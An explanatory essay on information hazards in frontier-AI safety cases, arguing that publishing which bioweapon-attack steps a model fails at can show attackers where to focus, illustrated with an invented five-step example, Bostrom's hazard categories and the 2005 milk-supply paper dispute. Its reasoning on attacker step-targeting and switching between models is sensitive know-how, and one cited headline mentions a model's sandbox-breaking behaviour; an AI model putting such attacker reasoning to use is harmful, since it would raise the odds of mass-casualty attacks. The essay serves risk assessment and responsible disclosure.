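# Information hazards in documenting which attack steps are bottlenecks

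## Why evidence that a model fails at the hard steps can help an attacker

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon. When the tests suggest that a model would be of little help, the company has reason to publish that finding and explain it. These attacks take many steps, and most people who attempted one would fail at one of a few hard steps, so the most direct explanation is that the model gives no real help with those. To prove this, the company must state which steps they are and how it tested the model on them. Someone planning an attack can learn from the same pages where to put effort. Researchers call this kind of risk, which arises from spreading true information, an information hazard.

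### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The method comes from older industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following fixed rules for product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to object that these rules did not make developers examine the safety of the whole system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers might apply the method to the most capable general-purpose models. The developer writes the case, and a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it. The result goes to whoever decides on the release, such as a board of directors or a regulator. These decision-makers are to assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

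Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives are the requirements a system must meet to count as safe enough. In their example, the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must stay below one in ten million. The arguments link the evidence to the objectives. The scope sets the conditions, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Buhl and colleagues also report a standing criticism from other industries that safety cases can give false assurance because adequate ones are so hard to write and review.

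An inability argument is the claim in a safety case that a model lacks the capability needed to cause a given harm. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer claims that the model could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to, divides that claim into a set of capability limits, and gives evidence that the model stays below each one. This argument does not depend on safeguards, because if the model cannot help, it matters little whether a user gets round its filters or a thief copies it. But the argument holds only for a limited time, because models improve after release as people find better prompts and attach new tools. The sketch therefore includes a margin for a year of such gains and requires a new case once the margin is used up.

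An inability argument needs a threat model, which describes who might cause a harm, by what steps and with what resources. The threat model includes an actor profile, which sets out the skills, money and access that the developer assumes one kind of attacker has. Developers have no common scale for these profiles. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a survey to which 96 experts contributed, "novice" typically means someone with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant subject, and "expert" means someone with a doctorate or more. In some evaluations, however, any member of the public counts as a novice, or only people with decades of experience count as experts, and some evaluations leave both words undefined. Two developers can therefore both report that their models do not help novices, but mean different groups of people.

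Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the model, compared with other available tools. The comparison matters because a model may give a correct and alarming answer that any search engine would also have returned. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes such comparisons, run with the company's Claude models. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The plans written with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher and contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic rightly calls written trials of this sort imperfect proxies for the real thing, since writing a good plan is not the same as completing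 an attack. The developer still has to judge how much a difference in scores changes the chance of success.

A bottleneck is a step in an attack at which most attempts by a given kind of attacker would fail. Which steps qualify depends on the attacker, because a step that stops almost every novice may be routine for a specialist.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose that an attack has five steps, A to E. The steps and all the figures are invented and correspond to no real attack. For one actor profile, working with ordinary tools, the chances of completing the steps are 0.9, 0.8, 0.05, 0.7 and 0.5. Each figure is conditional: it gives the chance of completing that step for an attacker who has completed all the steps before it. The chance of completing the whole attack is therefore the product of the five:

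0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0126, or 1.26%.

Now compare two AI models. The "broad" model helps at A, B and D, and the "narrow" model helps only at C.

| Step (invented) | Ordinary tools | With the broad model | With the narrow model | Most that help at this step alone could multiply success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 20 |
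| D | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| E | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Whole attack | 1.26% | 2.03% | 12.6% | |

The broad model multiplies the attacker's chance of success by about 1.6, and the narrow model multiplies it by 10. The multiplier is the product, over all the steps, of each step's new chance of success divided by its old one. Improving a step that already succeeds nine times in ten can therefore contribute a factor of at most about 1.1, while improving Step C, which succeeds one time in twenty, can contribute a factor of at most 20.

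Across the five steps, the attacker's mean chance of success per step is 0.67 with the broad model and 0.68 with the narrow one, yet the whole attack is about six times as likely to succeed with the narrow model. If a developer published only these averages, a reviewer could not see that difference.

The inability argument depends on C for the same reason. If a model made A, B, D and E certain and left C at 0.05, the whole attack would succeed 5% of the time, four times the original figure, and no further help at those four steps could raise it. A developer who can show that the model does not raise C can therefore set an upper limit on the uplift, even if the model helps a lot with the other steps. That limit is only as reliable as the figure for C. A model that raised C from 0.05 to 0.2 and changed nothing else would also multiply the attack's chance of success by four.

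An attacker can do the same calculation. Suppose the attacker has the time and money to work on only one step, and can halve the chance of failing at that step. Picking a step at random gives the attacker, on average, a 3.9% chance of completing the attack, while knowing to pick C gives a 13.2% chance. Knowing which step to work on therefore more than triples the chance of success, even without any technical instructions. This is an attention hazard, meaning an information hazard that comes from pointing to a fact's importance, even if the fact is already public.

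This calculation somewhat overstates the benefit to the attacker. Halving the failures at C would probably take far more effort than halving them at A, because whatever makes C hard also makes it hard to improve. An attacker who has already failed at C would also learn little from reading that it is hard. People who have not started would learn the most, and many of them fit the novice profile that developers had in mind when they first wrote inability arguments.

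The same model can pass for one actor profile and fail for another. Suppose a second invented attacker has specialist training and completes C with a chance of 0.6, while the other four figures stay the same. This attacker succeeds 15.1% of the time without any model. The narrow model doesn't help, because it only brings people up to 0.5 at C. The broad model still multiplies success by 1.6, which takes the specialist from 15.1% to 24.4%. That is a rise of more than nine percentage points, compared with less than one for the first attacker. The specialist faces no step at which most attempts fail, so an argument that relies on a bottleneck does not apply.

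Multiplying the five success rates also ignores the possibility that an attacker finds a route around C or tries C again. If failures at C were due to luck and the attacker could make ten independent attempts, the chance of passing C at least once would be 40% rather than 5%. If they were due to a lack of skill, the tenth attempt would probably fail like the first. A 5% success rate is consistent with either explanation, so a reviewer has to know why the step is hard.

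### What a reviewer needs and an attacker could use

To check an inability argument, a reviewer needs the list of steps, the reasons why each one is hard, and the model's scores on them. The reviewer can use the list to look for an easier route that the developer missed and to check whether C is the hardest step for the actor in question. The reasons help the reviewer judge whether a model, or some other tool, could remove the difficulty. The scores are the evidence that this model does not remove it.

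An attacker could use all three. The list shows where to spend effort, as in the sum above, and the reasons show what to learn or whom to recruit. Less obviously, the scores show when to follow the model's advice, as at steps A, B and D, where it scores high, and when to look for help elsewhere.

The evidence that a good safety case ordinarily requires makes the conflict worse. Buhl and colleagues would expect it to include a record of how experts set the capability limits, with the method, the experts' names and the results, and an evaluation report with the script for running the tests. Without these, a reviewer would have to take the developer's word. In the Anthropic trials, the graders used a rubric that covers key steps toward a weapon. Anthropic could publish the participants' marks and withhold the rubric, but readers need to know what earned the marks to judge what they mean.

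People who hold such evidence already withhold it. Bengio reported in January 2025 that the most important evidence on malicious actors, including their "technical bottlenecks", was kept confidential to prevent misuse, and that AI safety assessments relating to biological weapons were confidential for the same reason. Some evidence is withheld because of confidentiality agreements or government classification, and some because of a concern that publishing it would draw attention to the more promising routes to a weapon, which is an attention hazard.

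The second edition of the report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), was published in February 2026. Its section on biological and chemical risks does not repeat the sentence about bottlenecks, but the evidence has still not become public. Bengio and colleagues list information hazards, legal constraints and treaties among the reasons these risks are hard to assess. Researchers who study how far AI could assist weapons development, or who publish their findings, may unintentionally break national security law or a weapons convention. Many therefore test models on harmless procedures that resemble the dangerous ones. Governments often classify the relevant data, particularly on the use of AI by states. Developers report their evaluations in varying detail, and sometimes withhold the results altogether as too sensitive. Bengio and colleagues judge that this gap adds to already substantial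 uncertainty about the size of the risk. An outside reader cannot tell whether the missing evidence would support a developer's claim or undermine it.

### Inability claims that developers still make

For some years, the usual claim was that models could not help novices make known weapons, and there was evidence for it. Anthropic cites a 2023 experiment, similar in design to its own trials, that found no statistically significant difference between attack plans people wrote with a language model and those they wrote with the internet alone. In 2025 the leading developers stopped relying on that claim for their strongest models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections against misuse for weapons because it could no longer rule out uplift to people with a basic background in science or engineering. Since releasing ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, OpenAI has applied the biology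 safeguards for the "High" capability level in its safety framework. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk under Google DeepMind's framework, and the company added mitigations.

None of the three companies said it had proved its model dangerous. Bengio and colleagues recount that OpenAI called its step precautionary and said it lacked definitive evidence, and that Anthropic reasoned in much the same way. But the developer bears the burden of proof in a safety case, so an inability argument fails once the developer cannot rule out the capability. The case for release must then rest on safeguards, on control over who may use the model, or on a claim that the model cannot do something harder.

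For novel weapons, Anthropic uses an inability argument, inferring a limit on harm from things its models do badly. Its policy now has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. According to its September 2026 summary of the tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, a model at the first threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could replace rare expert talent in developing new ones. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict, partly because the model had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

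The verdict did not change in November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes the system card at length and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2. In an exercise on two research scenarios, 27 of the 32 participants said that they could not have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, against 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Yet no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found pervasive failures of judgement in the model's work. So the model saved skilled people a great deal of time on plans that the graders did not expect to work. Mowshowitz asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, but the passages he quotes don't include one, so an outsider cannot tell how close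 the model is to it.

Anthropic also updated its policy's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objected that the new wording considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise and leaves out other ways it might contribute to a novel weapon. If he is right, "below CB-2" ruled out less in September than it had in June. Anthropic had already written that the decision for Mythos 5, released that June, was much less clear than for previous models, and that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers.

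Developers also still rely on inability claims for weaker models. In September 2025 Anthropic ran its real-time filters for dangerous biology only on models for which it could not rule out meaningful uplift, which at that date meant only the Claude Opus 4 family. For every other Claude model, it was in effect still relying on inability. Its current products partly reflect the same reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is open to everyone behind strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's safeguards block a biology request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). To do this, Anthropic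 needs to think only that an answer from Opus 5 adds less to what an attacker could achieve than one from Fable would, even if it does not think Opus 5 harmless.

Such claims can become outdated quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 remained far from substituting for its research staff and that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development attributable to AI. In November, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, it said in its S-1, the document a firm files with United States regulators before selling shares to the public, that it had met its threshold for AI research and development. It based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. That threshold is unrelated to weapons, but a developer could withdraw a claim about a bottleneck step in the same way, and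 any details published to support the claim would stay public.

The remaining claims also hold only for particular actor profiles. A statement that a model does not help novices does not cover trained people, and some of a developer's users are trained. In September 2026 CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that the company had blocked scientists who were using its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". For attackers with this kind of training, the steps that stop a novice may be no obstacle, so an inability argument would have to rest on the steps that still stop a specialist. Evidence about those steps is more sensitive, because the people who could use it can already do the rest. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know more than it does about such actors' plans and intentions, so a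 developer may have to choose its actor profiles without seeing the best evidence on who the attackers are.

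## Deciding which details of the case are dangerous to publish

A developer that wants to publish part of its safety case without telling attackers which steps are hard has to go through the case item by item. An item is anything the developer could publish or withhold separately, such as a score, the name of a step or a sentence about method.

Biologists have faced this choice for longer than AI developers have. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* notes that the AI industry has no common approach to evaluating biological models for risk. It draws a close parallel with dual-use research, which people could use for protection or for harm. Scientists and policymakers have spent years working out which forms of that research pose serious risks.

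### Kinds of hazard in a list of bottlenecks

Most of the vocabulary comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) sorts the risks of spreading true information partly by the form in which the information is shared. The most familiar category is the data hazard, in which specific data, such as a weapon's blueprint, create the danger. In a safety case, the likely data hazards are answer keys, grading rubrics and transcripts in which the model gave correct help. A list of step names may contain no data hazards, so a developer that checked only for those would approve the list for publication.

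An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details, because a well-prepared reader can work those out. Sometimes the reader only needs to learn that something is possible. If a safety case mentioned that a small team had completed a harmless version of Step C in the invented five-step attack, an attacker would learn that small teams can do it.

Attention hazards are the most important information hazards for a list of bottlenecks. Bostrom explains that an attacker has countless ways to do harm and must search for the one most likely to work. Pointing out a few promising options shortens that search, even if every option is already in print. He adds that the better defenders focus on their greatest weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions become to an opponent. A list that experts have carefully checked is therefore more dangerous than a careless one.

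A template hazard arises when someone can copy a pattern. Bostrom's examples are a bad role model and a firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor may imitate. The idea extends to a threat model, because a sequence of steps with people and resources assigned to each is also a project plan. A set of practice tasks for human test subjects could likewise serve as a training course.

Bostrom lists two further forms. A signalling hazard comes from what a communication reveals about the sender. For example, readers might infer from a heavily blacked-out page which step worries the developer. An evocation hazard comes from how something is told, since a vivid account can stir up states of mind that dry prose would not. A developer can avoid the evocation hazard by writing plainly, without withholding anything a reviewer needs.

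He also classifies hazards by their effects. An enemy hazard is the risk that an opponent grows stronger by obtaining information, and he notes that military research often produces the information that the enemy later obtains. Safety testing can also produce information that helps an attacker. If a developer pays people to attempt harmless versions of all five steps and finds that 5% succeed at step C, nobody may have had that figure before, even though the steps themselves may already be public.

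Bostrom does not estimate how common or serious these harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of information. A developer can use his categories to notice a hazard, but needs something else to decide what to do about it.

### Four facts about a hard step

A safety case could reveal four facts about Step C: that it is hard, why it is hard, how to overcome it, and that the model fails at it. People easily treat these as a single secret and then publish too much or too little.

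The fact that C is hard is an attention hazard. The reason it is hard is closer to an idea hazard, because an attacker who knows it can decide whether to try again or look for someone more skilled. Instructions for overcoming C are a data hazard. They are unnecessary for an inability argument, but they can enter the case unnoticed, for example in the answer key to a test.

The public most needs to know that the model failed at step C, because the argument rests on that failure. But a developer has little reason to report a failure at an unimportant step, so readers will infer that C matters. The developer can avoid this by reporting that the model stayed below a set limit at every step the argument depends on, without identifying the steps.

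A developer that withholds only the instructions still publishes the bottleneck. One that withholds all four facts leaves outsiders with nothing to assess.

### Questions to ask about each item

The procedure consists of five questions, which the developer answers in writing for every item:

1. What would an attacker learn from it?
2. Would the attacker have found it anyway?
3. Which actor profile gains the most?
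4. What do defenders and reviewers gain?
5. Can the developer undo the release?

In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) reserve the highest level of risk for information that adds significantly to the harm someone could do with what is already widely available. They also expect the hardest piece of a project to be the most hazardous to disclose, because disclosing it removes the most difficulty for an attacker. That piece need not be an experimental result. Information can also replace other resources, so details that would save an attacker money or staff deserve particular care.

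Developers can roughly estimate how likely an attacker was to find an item anyway. In the invented example, knowing to work on C raised the attacker's chance of success from 3.9% to 13.2%, but this assumes that attackers would otherwise pick a step at random. If seven in ten would have chosen C without help, their average chance is 9.7% before publication, and publication multiplies it by 1.4 rather than 3.4. A developer could estimate how many would choose C by giving people who fit the actor profile a few days with open sources and asking which step they expect to be hardest. The developer would have to guard their answers as closely as the list.

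How risky it is to publish a detail depends on who the attackers are. Lewis and colleagues see little harm in sharing easily discovered facts if they expect a few highly sophisticated attackers, who probably know them or soon will. If they expect many unsophisticated attackers, they think publishing even an easy fact can be risky, because many of these attackers would never have discovered it alone. This is a problem for publishing inability arguments, which developers most often make about novices.

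Some attackers cannot use what they learn. Lewis and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which only large, state-like organisations could build even with perfect knowledge. An explanation of why C is hard might be useless to a novice but valuable to a specialist who lacks one technique. The developer should therefore answer the questions separately for each actor profile and base the decision on the worst answer.

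To judge what reviewers gain from an item, the developer can ask which claims it would let a reader check. If there are none, nothing is lost by withholding it. Otherwise the loss can be serious, as in a case that Lewis and colleagues describe. Researchers believed they had found a new type of toxin that existing treatments did not neutralise. Because no treatment was known, they published without the genetic sequence, with the journal's agreement. Withholding it also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, their results contradicted the original findings about the sequence and the treatments. The researchers had acted responsibly, but withholding the sequence had made their mistake harder to find.

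A developer can publish withheld information later, but cannot recall it once it is published. Lewis and colleagues add that information can grow more hazardous with time, for instance when a technique that an attack relies on becomes much cheaper. They advise caution when a hazard is uncertain, because underestimating it is usually worse than overestimating it. They also conclude that information clarifying the size of a hazard is very valuable, so a developer unsure about an item should ask someone who knows more before deciding to keep it secret permanently.

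If the answers conflict, the developer can look for another way to present the item, such as giving a total instead of separate figures. Lewis and colleagues recommend the form of disclosure that most favours defenders over attackers, and call for more options between full openness and full secrecy. They also want researchers to consider hazards before doing the work. If a developer sorts its planned test results into publishable and hazardous before it hires outside testers, it will have fewer people to ask to keep quiet afterwards.

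### Items that become dangerous in combination

Lewis and colleagues compare some harmful projects to a puzzle. Each piece of information is less hazardous when more of the other pieces are unknown. The hazard of a detail therefore depends on what the developer and everyone else have already published.

Suppose that a developer blacks out the success rate at C with ordinary tools, but publishes the other four rates and the figure of 1.26% for the whole attack. The four published rates multiply to 0.252, and 0.0126 divided by 0.252 is 0.05, so any reader can restore the missing number. Averages can reveal it too. If one document gives the mean success rate over all five steps as 0.59, and a later one gives the mean over A, B, D and E as 0.725, the rate at C is:

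5 × 0.59 − 4 × 0.725 = 0.05.

Using letters hides the names of the steps only until someone publishes the same attack as an ordered list, because a reader can then match the third letter to the third entry. A developer that writes 200 questions about C and 20 about each of the other steps also reveals that C is important, even without naming it or giving a score. After sorting the items one by one, the developer therefore has to ask the five questions again about everything it plans to publish, combined with its earlier documents.

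A published failure can also combine with information about other tools. In the example, the untrained attacker had at best a 12.6% chance of completing the attack with one model. An attacker who used the "broad" model at A, B and D and the "narrow" one at C would do better:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.203, or 20.3%.

With both models' scores for each step, an attacker would know which model to use at each one. The broad model's developer could truthfully report that its model does not help at step C, and the attacker could use that report to decide when to switch models. The figures here are invented, so they show that switching could help an attacker but are not evidence that attackers do it. An attacker might also learn by trial which model gives good advice, but if each failed attempt takes a lot of time or money, published scores would save much of it.

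### Sorting the items in the five-step example

The table applies the questions to six items from the invented case. The human baseline is how well people perform on the same tasks without the model, and elicitation is testers' effort to get the model's best performance.

| Item | What an attacker could gain | What a reader could check | Decision for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step names | A plan and, together with the scores, the step to concentrate on | Whether the developer missed an easier route | Withhold |
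| Number of test items | By step, a hint about which step matters; in total, very little | Whether the test was large enough | Publish the total |
| Scores | When to trust the model and when to use another tool | Whether the model stayed below the limit | Publish only whether it did |
| Human baseline | The bottleneck itself, as a number | Whether the comparison was fair | Publish who took part and how many; withhold results |
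| Elicitation effort | Prompts and tools that improve the model's answers | Whether the testers tried hard enough | Publish the hours and general methods; withhold the prompts |
| Actor profile | For a novice, almost nothing; for a specialist, which skills are enough | Whom the claim covers | Publish, with specialist skills in general terms |

The human baseline is the hardest item to sort. A reviewer needs it to know whether the developer has identified the right step, but publishing the results for each step would reveal which steps are bottlenecks. If the developer publishes only the number and background of the participants, outsiders can judge whether the group matched the actor profile, but not whether C is hard. The actor profile is much easier to sort. It should be published, because a statement that the model "does not help" has no definite meaning without it. "Withhold" applies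 only to the public, since a developer can sort its other readers into tiers and show each tier more than the public sees.

The published entries contain no figures for individual steps, so neither calculation that recovered the rate at C would work on them.

### The 2005 dispute over a paper on the food supply

A 2005 dispute shows how two careful readers can disagree about the same details. Stanford professor Lawrence Wein and graduate student Yifan Liu had modelled a terrorist attack on part of the American food supply and recommended defences. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) had accepted their paper. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*, Wein had briefed senior officials and industry representatives the previous autumn. When the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had no objection.

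PNAS planned to publish the paper online on 30 May. Cohen (2005), in *HHS Asks PNAS to Pull Bioterrorism Paper*, reports that the journal announced it to journalists on 25 May. Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the Department of Health and Human Services, learned of it the next evening, although Wein had sent his office a draft months before. The following morning Simonson wrote to Bruce Alberts, president of the academy that publishes the journal, asking him not to publish the paper, and PNAS postponed it. On 30 May, however, *The New York Times* printed an opinion piece by Wein, accepted before the delay, that described the study in some detail.

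In his letter, Simonson called the paper a "roadmap for terrorists". HealthDay's *Bioterrorists Could Poison Milk Supply With Botulism* quotes his complaint about "very detailed information on vulnerability nodes" in the supply chain. He told Cohen that people had already widely discussed the basic idea, and that he objected to "the granularity of the detail".

*Bioterror paper gets online* (Check, 2005) reports that PNAS published the paper on 28 June without substantive changes. An accompanying editorial, *Modeling attacks on the food supply* (Alberts, 2005), gave the journal's reasons. Alberts wrote, in a passage quoted by the Los Angeles Times, that he could find no information important to a terrorist that was not immediately available on the web. He also argued that open criticism makes any analysis more reliable over time. *Federal officials fail at attempt to veil botulism report*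 (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2005) summarises his view that showing the results only to a small circle of officials would leave many people who could use them uninformed. Wein hoped that an informed public would press policymakers to act.

The department still disagreed, but the data were unclassified and it had no power to stop the journal. Simonson told Cohen that he had expected the request to draw more attention to the paper but had judged it right on balance. In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), part of a workshop summary, Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association counted coverage in more than 500 newspapers. Lewis and colleagues warn about such late attempts at secrecy because a public quarrel over a paper spreads its contents and lets attackers learn which approaches experts fear. The department could have raised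 its concerns privately when it received the draft.

The dispute also showed how little guidance editors had. In *Uncensored exchange of scientific results* (2003), a group of journal editors and authors had agreed that an editor should reject a paper or have it modified if its potential harm outweighed its benefits. PNAS gave the Wein paper the special security review it had promised in 2003. But Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that the 2003 statement was not enough and that journals needed "real guidelines". Alberts suggested that a new government advisory board on biosecurity, due to hold its first meeting two days later, take the paper as a case study.

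### Whether public facts can still be hazardous

Alberts looked for any single useful fact that a terrorist could not already obtain, while the department worried about how the facts were selected and arranged. Its spokesman later objected to the information "being packaged the way it was". Alberts and the department could both have been right, since a collection can be useful even if every fact in it was already available.

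The case for openness is strongest where secrecy hides mistakes. Detlefsen argued that government studies contradicted one of the paper's central assumptions, but he conceded that those studies were not public, so Wein could not have cited them and readers could not have checked his assumption against them. The security scholar Milton Leitenberg, another contributor to the workshop, also challenged the paper's assumptions, which he could do openly because the paper was in print. He thought that exaggeration had influenced American policy on bioterrorism. Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy can slow the response to an emergency and lead well-meaning people into accidental misuse.

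Those who worry about selection reply that availability is the wrong test. Detlefsen complained that the debate too often ends when someone says that terrorists already know everything in a paper. He wanted people to consider copycats as well, and quoted a summary of research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that media coverage influences criminals' techniques more than their motives. If so, a list of bottlenecks might change what a committed attacker does without creating new attackers. According to the same summary, though, nobody knows how media coverage relates to the number of copycat crimes. Detlefsen also had a commercial interest, since he feared that frightened consumers would stop buying milk.

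Two historical episodes suggest that an opponent's emphasis can influence which weapon an attacker pursues. According to Lewis and colleagues, Japan inferred from Western countries' public rejection of biological weapons in the Geneva protocols that these countries thought the weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them. They write that American concern about bioterrorism likewise prompted Al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. Neither attacker needed technical instructions from its opponents. But these are only two episodes, and they concern a whole class of weapon, so they reveal little about how much a ranked list of steps would help someone who has already chosen a weapon.

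The argument from selection is stronger for a list of bottlenecks. An attacker could perhaps find all five steps of the invented attack in a library, but would still have to work out that C is the bottleneck, and the list would give them that information. The public would also gain less from the list than from a paper like Wein's. Companies can repair a weakness in a supply chain, and voters can complain about it. But most attackers already fail at a bottleneck, and a developer can privately inform the comparatively few people who can keep it that way.

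A developer can apply this reasoning without a legal ban on publication. *Protecting Sensitive Information*, an essay on unclassified material that terrorists could use, argues that people resist handling such material more carefully partly because they wrongly assume that doing so requires draconian restrictions on speech. The sensitive material it describes includes assessments of weaknesses in infrastructure.

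But Alberts's point about criticism still applies to whatever a developer withholds. If the developer has misjudged which step is hardest, it may test its model thoroughly on the wrong step, and the outsiders most likely to notice the mistake cannot see the list.

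## Writing the argument without naming the steps

After deciding which details to withhold, a developer still has to write an argument that outsiders can follow. It can publish only the total uplift, put the same cap on every step, replace step names with letters, describe only broad phases, or report how the model performed on harmless tasks. These methods hide different details and fail in different ways, so a developer will usually need to combine several.

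### The structure of the argument

A developer can publish the structure of an inability argument even if it withholds most of the details. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such a structure for cyberattacks. That example is now mainly of historical interest for the strongest models. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (June 2026) described frontier models as already able to give cyberattackers meaningful uplift. But the structure works for any inability claim.

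The template consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, such as "this model cannot help an untrained attacker". Claims at the top are too vague to test, so the developer breaks them down until a piece of evidence, such as a test result, can support each one directly. An argument explains why the lower claims support the higher one. Goemans and colleagues mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition divides a claim into parts and depends on a side-claim that the list of parts is complete. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar, and depends on a side-claim that the two are similar enough. The template also records defeaters, reasons a claim could be false despite the evidence.

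Decomposition splits the claim "the model gives little help with the attack" into five claims, one for each of steps A to E in the invented attack, and a side-claim that no step is missing. Substitution then replaces "the model does not help at C" with "the model does not help people with a harmless task that needs the same skills". The developer can do both without naming a real step in public. Readers can then see where the argument could fail, but they can't tell whether it does.

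Goemans and colleagues describe more of the stages between the top claim and a test than Buhl and colleagues do in their sketch. The developer describes several risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. It tests at least the easiest ones, those that need the least sophisticated capabilities, because an AI model that cannot help with those is unlikely to be a concern elsewhere. This rule applies to whole attacks, whereas a bottleneck argument within a single attack depends on a hard step. The AI model may help with every easy step as long as it fails at a hard one.

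The template contains no numerical limit on risk because Goemans and colleagues thought that nobody could yet evaluate one reliably, and that a number would suggest more rigour than existed. They also acknowledged that their template treats each claim as true or false, although developers will be more confident in some claims than others. Their objection to numbers applies to the two phrasings that rely on numbers most, the total uplift and the common cap.

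### Publishing only the total uplift

The developer of the "broad" model, which helps at A, B and D, could publish only that the model multiplies an untrained attacker's chance of completing the attack by at most 1.6. This hides the names and number of the steps and the success rate at each one. It still shows the quantity that matters most to a release decision, and a regulator can compare it with a limit or another developer's figure.

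However, an outsider cannot check the figure. An expert who doubts the 1.6 cannot tell whether the problem is the list of steps, the success rate at C or the way the developer tested it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattacks, each with estimated chances of success with and without AI. It gives detailed results so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree, but even so it advises against using its exact numbers for decisions yet. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tried to derive common minimum standards for AI companies and found the available evidence on biological risk too thin to support a numerical one.

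Claiming "at most" also takes more evidence than claiming "about", because the figure of 1.6 comes from multiplying best estimates. Suppose that 120 people attempted a harmless version of C with the model and 6 succeeded, which is 5%, the same as with ordinary tools. If the true chance were 10%, six or fewer of the 120 would still succeed about 4% of the time, so the test only just rules out a chance that high. With C at 0.10 and the other steps unchanged, the attack would succeed 4.1% of the time, 3.2 times as often as with ordinary tools. A careful developer would therefore publish "about 1.6, and at most 3.2".

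The multiplier also applies only to the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Murray and colleagues estimate four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage done. They found that no single factor played the key role in the added risk across their scenarios. If the broad model also tripled the number of attempts, successful attacks would rise by a factor of 4.8, even though the multiplier for each attempt would still be 1.6.

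A total success rate can reveal a bottleneck if the developer publishes it for more than one actor profile. In the example, the untrained attacker succeeds 1.26% of the time with ordinary tools and the specialist 15.1%. The specialist is about 12 times as likely to succeed, and the actor profile describes the specialist's training, so a reader could guess which step that training helps with. The developer can avoid this by publishing only the multiplier, which for the broad model is 1.6 for both attackers.

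### Putting the same cap on every step

The developer could instead claim that the model multiplies the chance of success at any step by no more than 1.2. If the attack has five steps, the total uplift is then at most 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5. The cap doesn't single out any step, but it indicates that the developer examined all of them, and readers can check the calculation.

The broad model exceeds this cap at D. It multiplies the chance of success by 1.06 at A, 1.19 at B and 1.29 at D, and doesn't help at C or E. The total is only 1.6, well within the promised 2.5, but the claim is still false. If the developer makes an exception for one step, it invites readers to work out which one. If it raises the cap to 1.3, the limit on the total becomes 3.7, more than twice the actual figure.

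The problem gets worse as models improve. For example, the model that makes A, B, D and E certain and leaves C unchanged has a total uplift of about 4. It doubles the chance of success at E, so the cap has to be at least 2, and five steps with a cap of 2 allow a total uplift of 32. The developer knows that the real limit under this cap is 7.9, because a step that already succeeds nine times in ten cannot double, but to show this it would have to publish the success rates it wants to hide. A common cap therefore works well only for a model that helps with almost nothing.

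The cap also means little unless readers know how many steps there are, because developers can divide the same attack into few steps or many. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), for example, divides a cyberattack into six steps and then splits one of them into two separate probabilities. A cap of 1.2 per step allows a total multiplier of about 2.5 over five steps, but 6.2 over ten. A developer could also get a step with a multiplier of 1.44 under the cap by splitting it into two steps of 1.2 each. Developers should therefore settle their list of steps before testing and publish the number of steps.

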